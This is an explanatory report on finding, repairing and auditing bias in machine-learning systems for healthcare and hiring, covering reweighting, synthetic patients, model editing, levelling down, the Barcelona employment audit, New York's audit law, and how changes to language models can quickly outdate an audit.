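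In EquityMedQA, a model could agree with human raters on most answers and still be useless for finding bias. A model that never reported any bias would agree with the majority of physicians on 234 of the 238 answers (98%) and with the consumers on 79%. It is more informative to report, for each group of raters, how many of the answers flagged by that group were also flagged by the model.

Models used as judges have their own biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that they favour their own text. It also describes two small models that gave nearly the same ratings every time but agreed only weakly with people. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), models from the same family can share gaps in their knowledge, and performance fell when one evaluation moved from English to Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. If a chatbot repeats the myth that Black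 people have thicker skin, a related model may well accept it. Using several small models from different families would reduce this risk, and they can match human ratings better than one large model, but they may all have learned the myth from the same medical texts.

It is also unclear which people a model should agree with. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared how models and experts rated chatbots' answers to people in a mental health crisis. Llama 4 Scout tended to be generous, giving a higher rating than the experts in 35% of cases and a lower one in 7%. GPT-4o mini had no overall tendency either way, but it looked slightly too harsh or too generous depending on which expert served as the standard. That study was about harm, and people disagree at least as much about bias.

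A model can still take over some of the work if the team tests it first. The team can give it a mix of sound answers and answers with errors that specialists have already confirmed, such as the one about skin, then count the errors it misses and the sound answers it flags. If it does well, it can go through thousands of answers and send the suspicious ones to people. People should also read a random sample of the answers it didn't flag, because otherwise nobody would discover the kinds of bias it can't recognise.

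## Correcting the bias

Once a team knows why a model is biased, it has to choose a repair that addresses that cause, then check that the repair worked.

### Matching the repair to the cause

The usual repairs fit different causes and need different judgements from the expert.

| Repair | When it fits | What the expert has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | The model predicts the wrong thing | Which recorded outcome comes closest to what matters |
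| Collect data | A group has too few records, or poor ones | Who is missing and where to find them |
| Generate data | A group has too few records and the team can't get more | Whether an invented case could be a real person |
| Reweight the data | A group is small but its records are sound | Whether those records are reliable enough to count for more |
| Constrain training | The model achieves its accuracy at one group's expense | Which gap to limit, and how much accuracy to give up |
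| Edit the model | The faulty part of a readable model is visible | Whether a strange pattern is an error or a fact |
| Adjust cut-off scores | The team can't change the model | How many false alarms are worth one more case found |
| Stop using the system | No repair is good enough | Whether people would be better off with what replaces it |

Most research tries to correct bias by changing how the model is trained. Of the 341 publications that *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers, 212 change the training, 123 change the data and 56 change the outputs, with some using more than one approach. Changing the training suits researchers, who control their own models, better than it suits a hospital that bought one. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) adds that training methods designed to work with every kind of model may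 perform somewhat worse.

*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 medical studies published up to November 2022, and 85% of them reported that a repair had reduced bias. But none tested its repair in a real clinical setting, and researchers who design a repair have little reason to publish its failure. Only three studies changed what the model was trained to predict, including the two on medical costs and knee pain.

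Reweighting makes some records count for more in training. If the data for a heart-attack model covers 800 men and 200 women, a weight of four for each woman gives both sexes equal influence. But if ten of the women have a wrong diagnosis, those errors now count as forty, so a cardiologist should check the records first. Hashky and Ragan also warn that careless changes to the data can lead to overfitting, where a model learns the details of its training records too closely and does badly on new ones. Still, reweighting can work better than deleting a sensitive input. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a study of patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, in which reweighting reduced racial bias in risk scores for postpartum depression more than leaving out race did.

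Repairs can also move errors from one group to another. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of Americans who took medication for opioid addiction as outpatients. The models overestimated the chance that Black patients would leave treatment early. The researchers tried reweighting, constrained training and new cut-off scores. These methods narrowed some gaps between groups, but often raised the error rate for other patients or made the models worse overall. An addiction specialist would have to judge how much that matters, which depends on whether a clinic uses the score to offer extra support or to refuse people a place.

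Cut-off scores are easy to change, but changing them has drawbacks. In *Mitigating Sociodemographic Bias in Opioid Use Disorder Prediction*, new cut-offs raised the true positive rate in every group, but accuracy fell and more people without the disorder got a positive result. The researchers could have narrowed the gap between groups further, but stopped to keep accuracy at 50% or more, the level a coin toss would reach. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a model for detecting opioid misuse that missed more cases in some ethnic groups. Using race-specific cut-offs and recalibrating each group's scores only partly solved the problem.

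These surveys collect ways of improving models, so a team can't use them to decide when to abandon one. The expert has to compare the system with whatever would replace it. If caseworkers make equally biased decisions without a score, removing the system won't help the people affected. If they do better without it, using the system during repairs causes avoidable harm, and the team should at least suspend it until the repairs are done.

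### Inventing patients to fill the gaps

Real records are usually better than synthetic ones, but collecting and labelling them can take too long or cost too much. Developers then sometimes use software that learns the patterns in existing records and generates new ones. The software can produce impossible records, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18, which is in the underweight range.

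Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, let healthcare workers steer this process. They started with a model that predicts type 2 diabetes with 93% accuracy, built from data on 4,303 patients. They recruited 35 people online, including doctors, nurses, paramedics and medical researchers. Each participant looked for groups with few records, then chose which kinds of patient the software should generate and how many. Participants corrected or deleted the generated records before retraining the model. They had up to 30 minutes and could repeat these steps several times.

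Their main task was to increase the representation rate, which compares each subgroup with the largest one:

*r*ₐ = *n*ₐ / max(*n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ)

Here *n*ₐ is the number of records in subgroup *a*, and *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the sizes of all the subgroups of the same variable. If 500 patients have a mild form of a disease, 150 a moderate form and 250 a severe form, the representation rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. The researchers also measured coverage, which depends on whether each subgroup reaches a minimum size. If the minimum were 200, the moderate group would be too small.

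Of the 35 participants, 31 improved both scores, on average by about 4% for representation and 6% for coverage. Twenty-four also raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and nobody lowered it. For comparison, the researchers had a program search for the settings that gave the best representation, without using any medical knowledge. This raised accuracy by 0.86%, and the participants' average was 1.3% higher still. (That last figure seems to leave out the 11 people whose accuracy didn't change. Including them would shrink the lead to about 0.6%.)

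Participants who raised accuracy made about as many edits as the others, but made over 28% more edits to diagnostic measures such as blood glucose and cholesterol. Software can easily generate a blood pressure and a cholesterol level that are each plausible but don't belong in the same patient, and someone who treats diabetes may notice the mismatch. The generated records were worst when participants asked for more records than there were real patients to imitate. Some participants generated over 50,000, far more than anyone could check in half an hour.

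This doesn't prove that medical knowledge made the difference, because no laypeople did the same task. A careful layperson with a reference table could also have caught the obese patient who was underweight. The automated program was a weak comparison because it was designed to improve representation rather than accuracy. Participants could see the accuracy after retraining and try again, so it isn't surprising that nobody lowered it. The best evidence that expertise helped is that doctors improved representation more than nurses and other staff, but even the doctors' models weren't significantly more accurate.

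A better representation rate also doesn't guarantee equal error rates. If software expands the records of the 150 patients with moderate disease to 500, their representation rate rises from 0.3 to 1.0, but the new records are all variations on the original 150. If doctors misdiagnosed some of those patients, the software may copy the mistakes. Bhattacharya and colleagues reported the model's overall accuracy, but not how its error rate changed in each group. A rate of 1.0 isn't always the right goal either, because some conditions really are rarer than others. One participant said it was unrealistic to expect every category to be balanced.

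After the participants' edits, the variables in the data were more strongly correlated with one another. Bhattacharya and colleagues think the participants had restored real medical relationships that the original data didn't show, but the result may also be a warning that experts can edit out real but unusual cases. One participant described a very low body mass index with very high blood pressure as "weird", because thin patients generally have low blood pressure. Some thin people do have high blood pressure, and they may be the patients a model has too little data on. Removing every unusual case would make the data fit textbook patterns more closely but represent the hospital's patients less accurately.

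### Editing a model by hand

An expert can correct what a readable model has learned without changing the data. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a program for editing the kind of model that Caruana and his colleagues built for pneumonia. A doctor selects part of an input's curve and flattens it, smooths it or makes it rise steadily. The program immediately recalculates the model's accuracy.

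A doctor on the team used it on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk rose with fever but dipped between 103 and 104°F. The doctor could think of no good medical reason for the dip and suspected that colleagues had delayed treating these children to see whether medicine would bring down the fever. The dip could make a sick child look healthier, so the doctor flattened it. But the doctor kept a sudden rise in risk at very high blood pressure, although those readings were probably errors, because a false alarm for sepsis does less harm than a missed case. Wang and colleagues say they might edit a model for prostate cancer screening the other way, since false alarms do more harm there.

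The team also edited the pneumonia model, which predicted a much lower risk of death for patients over 100, perhaps because there were so few of them. The team raised the predicted risk for these patients to that of slightly younger ones. The change affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program and produced two more false alarms, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer. The team removed the effect of asthma from the model, which gives patients with asthma an average risk, though doctors might argue that even this is too low.

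A small change in accuracy doesn't show that an edit is sensible, because a prejudiced edit may change accuracy just as little. Suppose a doctor believes that women exaggerate chest pain and reduces its effect on the model's estimate of their risk. If other doctors at the hospital share that belief and have missed heart attacks in women, the records contain the same mistake, and the edit could even appear to make the model more accurate.

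Even people without an obvious prejudice edit the same model differently. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt, and five of the seven thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with credit. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought applicants shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. Another left the pattern in place, and another wanted to ask finance experts first. An applicant's chance of a loan could therefore depend on who edited the model.

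GAM Changer records every edit with the time and a reason, lets users undo it, and makes them confirm all changes before saving. It can also show accuracy for a single group, such as women. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users could still end up "injecting harmful bias". As a further check, a second expert who hasn't seen the first one's edits could mark the curves that look wrong. The team could then change a curve only if both experts agree or someone finds outside evidence for the change.

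### Closing a gap by making a group worse off

Constrained training and new cut-off scores can make two groups equal without helping the group that was worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down and uses cancer screening as an example. Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients will develop lung cancer, and another 1,000 in each group won't (the numbers are invented). A hospital offers a scan to everyone whose score is above a cut-off.

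| Cut-off scores | Cancers found in Black patients | Cancers found in white patients | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 60 | 80 | 100 | 160 |
| Lower for Black patients | 70 | 80 | 140 | 190 |
| Lower for Black patients, higher for white patients | 70 | 70 | 135 | 195 |
| Much lower for Black patients | 80 | 80 | 210 | 250 |

The change in the second row helps ten Black patients but causes 40 more false alarms. The change in the third row closes the remaining gap by missing ten more cancers in white patients, and it helps no Black patients. The hospital now misses 60 cancers, as many as before the repair. A report that gave only the gap between groups would still show complete success.

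Software often selects the third row over the fourth because developers usually tell it to close the gap while keeping as much accuracy as possible. Changing the model's least confident decisions in both groups loses the least accuracy. Raising the worse-off group all the way means changing more confident decisions too, which causes more errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern in standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, where the disadvantaged group did better and the advantaged group did worse.

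They propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. If the hospital requires the model to find at least 70% of cancers in each group, the second row passes and there is no reason to make white patients worse off. Finding 80% in both groups would be better if the hospital can afford the scans. A lung specialist can say how much harm an unnecessary scan or a late diagnosis does, but the hospital's managers and patients also have a say in setting the minimum.

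Taking something from the better-off group sometimes benefits another group. If a care programme has 100 places, it can admit more people from one group only by admitting fewer from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that don't benefit anyone else. An expert can help tell these cases apart by saying whether the places, scans or loans are really limited.

### Different cut-offs and the law

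Separate cut-off scores also raise a legal question. Two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race or sex, which looks like disparate treatment even if the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. In American hiring the answer is fairly clear, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Elsewhere the answer depends on the field and the country, and a lawyer should review the plan before developers build it.

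Setting a minimum for every group still raises the question of whether separate cut-offs are lawful, because Mittelstadt and colleagues achieve it by adjusting each group's cut-off separately. They describe European Union law as more concerned than American law with substantive equality, which means giving people a real opportunity rather than just identical treatment. That concern can justify treating a disadvantaged group more favourably, but it doesn't make every separate cut-off lawful.

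The law may also permit an undesirable repair, such as taking a benefit away from everyone. After a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in 1971 the Supreme Court let the decision stand. In medicine, treating groups differently can be good practice, and the new kidney formula still uses different numbers for women and men. A clinician should be able to explain whether a separate cut-off reflects a difference between bodies or compensates for bad records. If the records are the problem, better records or a less discriminatory model might remove the need for separate cut-offs.

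### Checking the repair

The team should test the repaired model on data that was not used to train it or to choose the repair. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite an analysis of published fairness methods for image recognition, which found that none had used such data to measure error rates. Most of the methods had made groups more equal by lowering the average true positive rate for every group. The test data should not include synthetic records, because a model could do well on invented patients and badly on real ones. If the team tries ten repairs on the same test data and keeps the best, it needs another unused set to measure how well that repair works.

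A hospital can go further by running the model on current patients without showing staff its alerts, so it can't affect anyone's care. Gadhoumi and colleagues call this silent evaluation. The team later compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. This also reveals practical problems that may not show up in old records, such as a test result that arrives too late for the model to use.

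The results should include each group's true positive and false positive rates before and after the repair, as well as the gap between groups. They should also cover groups that the repair wasn't meant to help, and combinations such as older Black women, as far as sample sizes allow. In the opioid treatment study, a team that checked only the gap it was trying to close could have missed the new errors elsewhere. If the team edited a curve, it should look separately at the people whose scores changed, because they may be too few to affect the overall figures.

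The expert who first noticed the problem should then review individual cases. If a nurse noticed that a heart-attack model overlooked women who reported nausea instead of chest pain, she should see the women it now flags, the ones it still misses and the patients it no longer flags. The team should mix these with unchanged cases and hide which version of the model produced each result, since she may want her own explanation confirmed. A colleague who didn't work on the repair can review the same cases. Before either of them starts, the team should decide what result would make it undo the repair, and keep the old version so that it can be restored.

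## Auditing a deployed system

A hospital that has tested its repaired model knows how well the repair worked, but patients and regulators have only the hospital's word for it. An audit should give them better evidence. It also has to cover more than the model, because a deployed system's results depend on the staff who enter the data, the vendor who updates the software and the managers who act on the scores.

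### Who pays and who has access

Internal auditors work for the organisation that builds or uses the system. They can usually read the code, see the data and question colleagues, and they can raise a problem before launch. But their report goes to managers, who may keep it to themselves.

Commissioned auditors are outsiders hired by the organisation or its vendor. Their contract determines what they see and often what they may publish. For example, pymetrics paid researchers to inspect its hiring models, and they examined how the company had trained those models. Other researchers discovered the adverse impact only when they obtained the records of real applications.

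Independent auditors, such as journalists, academics and regulators, are not paid by the organization they audit and can publish what they find, but they usually have the least access to the system. ProPublica's reporters, for example, had to test COMPAS using public records.

Aircraft makers must have outside auditors check that the parts of an aircraft work together, according to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026). The auditors follow a set standard, and they test the whole system if the fault could arise there. AI audits often don't meet these conditions. The paper cites a count of measures for responsible AI in which 57% examined the model and only 3% the full system. It also found 58 publications on auditing AI systems beyond the model, but nearly two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

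### The steps of an audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues set out an internal audit in five stages: scoping, mapping the system and the people involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. Liu and colleagues adapted this audit for hospitals in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022), which has developers and clinicians share responsibility for it. Outside auditors also have to negotiate access and make sure somebody acts on the findings.

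| Step | What the auditor does | What the domain expert adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides which decisions, people and period to examine | Knows what happens to a case before and after the model scores it |
| Criteria | Turns a principle into tests with limits | Says which comparisons are fair |
| Access | Asks for data, documents, interviews and a way to run tests | Knows which records exist and who keeps them |
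| Evidence | Runs the tests and checks them against files and interviews | Writes realistic test cases and explains odd results |
| Findings | Ranks problems by severity and certainty | Judges how much harm each one does |
| Follow-up | Names who must fix what by when, then tests again | Checks whether daily practice has changed |

Limited access is the biggest problem for outside auditors. If they can only send questions to a model and read the answers, a dishonest company can give them fairer answers than it gives its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that auditors can't detect this if the company knows which answers the auditors would find plausible, because it can then choose answers that are both plausible and fair. The researchers suggest that auditors privately collect cases with known right answers. If the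 company's model gets too many of these cases wrong, the company may have altered its answers to look fair.

Domain experts are the obvious people to prepare such cases. A recruiter could write applications that any competent colleague would accept, and the auditor could mix them with ordinary ones. The company may object that detailed questioning lets outsiders copy its model. Ajarra and Basu (2026) confirm in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that reliable auditing conflicts with keeping a model secret, but they propose a way of questioning the model that reveals less of it.

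### Turning "non-discrimination" into a test

An auditor can't test whether a system is "non-discriminatory" until somebody defines what would count as failing. The main standards leave that decision to the organisation. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of NIST, the American standards institute, recommends that organisations evaluate bias, document the results, and consult domain experts and affected communities where necessary. IEEE 7003-2024, an engineering standard on algorithmic bias, calls for a "bias profile", a record of the organisation's decisions about bias over the system's life. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) for having sound procedures for managing AI, but the certificate doesn't show that a particular hiring tool treats women fairly.

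For an employment agency, a testable criterion might read: "In each salary band, over the past twelve months, the share of suitable women who reach a shortlist must be at least 80% of the share of suitable men." Almost every phrase requires a decision. A recruiter has to decide who is suitable and whether salary bands make sense in this labour market. A lawyer has to decide whether 80% is the right limit, since it comes from American guidelines and neither European Union nor Spanish law contains an equivalent figure.

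A statistician then has to say whether there is enough data. Suppose the agency shortlists 10% of men and 8% of women, which is exactly at the limit. The number of people of each sex needed for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual significance level, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

A small agency would rarely have 3,200 men and 3,200 women in one salary band. It could cover a longer period, use wider bands or review individual cases by hand, but it shouldn't report a statistically insignificant result as a pass. The criterion should also state what happens after a failure, because otherwise the agency can publish a bad result and change nothing.

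### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, finds candidates for employers. An employer sends in a vacancy, and an agency analyst turns it into search terms and filters. TalentClue, a commercial platform, returns matching profiles, and the analyst shortlists some of them. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) divided this process into seven stages and analysed about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

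Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The impact ratio is about 0.93 and the difference isn't statistically significant, so an auditor who compared only these figures would have passed the system. The hiring figure is itself uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically find out what employers do with its shortlists.

The shortlists themselves looked different:

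| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work but worse in better-paid and full-time work. In 15 of 20 sectors, the service also matched women to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than those it matched to men. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

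Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts choose the matches. An employment adviser might reply that people who want part-time work often say so in their profiles, and that a good analyst takes this into account. The data can't settle the argument because it omits candidates' skills, qualifications and experience, which are needed to compare women and men equally suited to a job. The candidate's gender is also missing from 24% of records, and the country of origin from 14.5%.

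The agency kept no record of its analysts' search terms or their reasons for excluding candidates. TalentClue lets users filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody logged when analysts did so. Neither the agency nor the audit team had access to the platform's matching logic, the weight it gives each signal or any fairness tests by the vendor. Galdón-Clavell therefore couldn't tell whether the gaps came from the mix of people who registered, the software or the analysts. Interviews could narrow down the causes. For example, an analyst might explain that employers who ask for "availability" usually mean someone without young children.

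The agency's caseworkers could also help explain why the data contains nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell counts this among the disparities that an audit of overall hiring figures would miss, but acknowledges that someone may have removed these people from the data. The caseworkers would know whether they had ever placed anyone in that age group.

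The figures for small groups are much weaker evidence. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the entries for non-binary candidates, compared with 11.89% for men, but that 3.51% is ten of only 285 entries, which may have come from far fewer people. The paper also reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. But it forwarded only about 0.5% of entries for Spanish candidates, and at that rate it would have forwarded only one or two of the 285.

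Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. If 24% of the entries lack a gender, about 378,000 have one, but the paper reports more than 240,000 each for men and women. It also reports 242 candidates from outside the European Union, with 0.077% of them forwarded to employers, which is less than one person. The main gaps between women and men are based on far more entries, but another team should check the data before anyone relies on the exact ratios.

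Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the shortlisting rate for both sexes fell from about 18% to about 9%. Halving everyone's chances would alone have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position probably improved, though the data doesn't show why.

A European research programme funded the audit and limited its scope to bias and fairness. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, which is a service such firms can sell. This commercial interest isn't a reason to reject the advice. The recommendations that cost least are to record search terms and to demand access to a vendor's test results before signing a contract.

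### What happened under New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless it has had an independent audit within the past year. Employers must commission the audit and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

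The auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary online and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Auditors can't estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, although American lenders do. They may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they may pool data from several employers, even ones that hire for different kinds of job. Pooling of this kind hid the adverse impact at pymetrics.

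The law requires no action if the audit results are bad, although other laws still forbid discrimination. It also doesn't apply when an employer searches a bank of CVs for people who haven't applied for the job, so much of the searching in Barcelona might fall outside it. Even where the law applies, an auditor wouldn't have to look at age or salary, where several of the Barcelona gaps appeared.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found that only about 5% had posted an audit. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* puts the number at 18, but it goes too far in describing them as the only ones that had complied, because some of the others may not use AI hiring tools.

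Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover them, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer can say that recruiters treat the score as one factor among many, and an outsider can't easily disprove it. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann calls this a loophole that many employers use.

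Nearly all the published results passed the four-fifths rule, according to Galdón-Clavell. This isn't very reassuring, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or withhold the result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 public audits they could find up to November 2024. They had great difficulty finding the documents and extracting the figures, and judged the audits incomplete as evaluations of bias.

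Auditors found the law hard to work under. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with people who worked under it. They described difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

The most thorough official review came in December 2025 from the New York State Comptroller, who checks the work of public bodies. The Comptroller's staff re-examined the published audits of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one problem. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that offers such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting.

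DCWP relied mostly on complaints and received hardly any. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But 75% of the test complaints that the Comptroller's staff phoned in to the city's hotline never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants also rarely know that a tool screened them. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence of how many employers break the law.

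DCWP's lack of expertise was part of the problem. In June 2025 its commissioner admitted to the city council that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office had specialists who could have helped, but DCWP didn't consult them when it reviewed the 32 companies.

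DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Since then, the department has gained a new commissioner, more money and a research division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their hiring tools, pricing models and chatbots.

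### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts more of the work on providers, the companies that develop AI systems. It classes hiring systems as high-risk and, as adopted, requires their providers to use data that represents the people concerned well enough for the system's purpose. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, for this purpose under strict conditions. That would help with the problem Dutch auditors had when they lacked data on students' origins.

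Providers must also assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Providers of hiring systems generally make this assessment themselves, so the Act doesn't guarantee an outside audit like the one in New York. Davis and colleagues add that the Act gives little guidance on how to conduct audits, who should take part or which qualities to examine.

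These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Galdón-Clavell reports that the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Existing anti-discrimination laws apply in the meantime.

In Barcelona, the provider has to monitor the system, but the agency holds the records of whom its analysts shortlist, so the two have to share data. The agency also doesn't know whether TalentClue compares keywords or uses a more advanced method to judge similarity. A simple keyword search may not count as AI under the Act, so an organisation may need the vendor's help to find out whether the law applies.

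### Who is fit to audit

New York's independence rules exclude anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. The rules don't require auditors to have any training, and DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor may choose and pay the auditor of its own tool, and its customers can rely on the result if they contributed data or are using the tool for the first time. An auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

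Strict independence also excludes the people who know a tool best. A recruiter who uses it every day shouldn't sign the audit, but she can give evidence. The auditor should interview her without her manager present and check what she says against the records. For example, if she says she never looks past the first page of results, the auditor should check the log to see which profiles she opened.

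One person rarely knows enough to audit a hiring tool. The team needs a statistician and an employment lawyer, and it helps to add a recruiter from another company and someone who has looked for work through a similar service. The report should state who paid for the audit, who set its scope, and what the auditors asked for and didn't get. The last item can explain gaps in the findings. In Barcelona, the audit couldn't identify a cause because the auditors didn't have the search terms and matching logic.

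### When the provider changes the model

In New York, an audit is valid for one year. But many employers now buy tools built on language models that another company runs and can change at any time, so the audited model may be replaced within months.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, measured how fast this happens. Language models acted as an investment fund and decided whether and how much to invest in a start-up. The business plan stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles. Facchini gave each profile to each model 25 times and repeated the experiment in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, for 248,400 requests in total.

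The clearest pattern was an advantage for founders from elite universities such as Harvard and Oxford. Facchini uses this advantage only to see how long a measurement stays true, without claiming that the advantage is unfair. Facchini measures it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation (how much the amounts vary).

Of the four models tested in 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available through the same service. Their providers' newer models still favoured elite founders, but to a different degree:

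| Provider | Model in September 2025 | *d* | Successor in September 2026 | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2411 | 0.23 | Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 |

Mistral's *d* more than doubled, although the gap in euros hardly changed, because the newer model's amounts varied less. DeepSeek's bias shifted mainly from how much founders received to whether they were funded at all. The older model funded elite founders only slightly more often (by 7 percentage points) but gave those it funded about €30,000 more. The newer model funded them 33 points more often and gave them about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by more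 than two-thirds, although the overall *d*, which counts refusals as zero, had more than tripled.

GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name, but its preference for elite founders had fallen to 0.37, and an advantage for French names over white American ones had dropped from 0.30 to zero. The overall pattern differed significantly from the year before, although no single change was certain once Facchini allowed for the small number of names. Five weeks later, the preference for elite founders was almost the same, at 0.38. Over those five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, also without a change of name.

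Providers promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, and they broke that promise in both cases Facchini could check. The study tested one kind of decision, and Facchini worked out most of the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data. The study shows that an audit can go out of date within a year, but not how often this happens with audits of hiring tools.

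Facchini recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, and a record of which version produced each answer. An employer can prepare by keeping a fixed set of test applications, written with recruiters, and running it every month. Running the set twice on the same day shows how much the answers vary by chance. If the answers in a later month differ from earlier ones by clearly more than that, the employer should ask the vendor what changed and call the auditor back.

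An organisation that runs a model on its own computers avoids this problem because it decides when the model changes, but its audit can still become outdated. In Barcelona the gap between women and men changed greatly over five years, although nobody had documented any retraining of the software. New analysts, a different mix of vacancies or a rush of applicants can also change who reaches a shortlist, and the agency's staff will usually know about these changes before they appear in any statistics.

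## Relying on professionals to catch bias in daily use

An audit examines a system perhaps once a year, but caseworkers, doctors and recruiters see its output every day. Many organisations rely on them to catch bias that the audit missed. This is called human oversight, meaning that a person reviews a system's outputs and can override them. A professional may know things about a case that were never recorded in the database, and somebody has to be accountable for the decision.

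### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows it is wrong. A separate article requires organisations that use a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set the share of a system's errors that overseers must catch.

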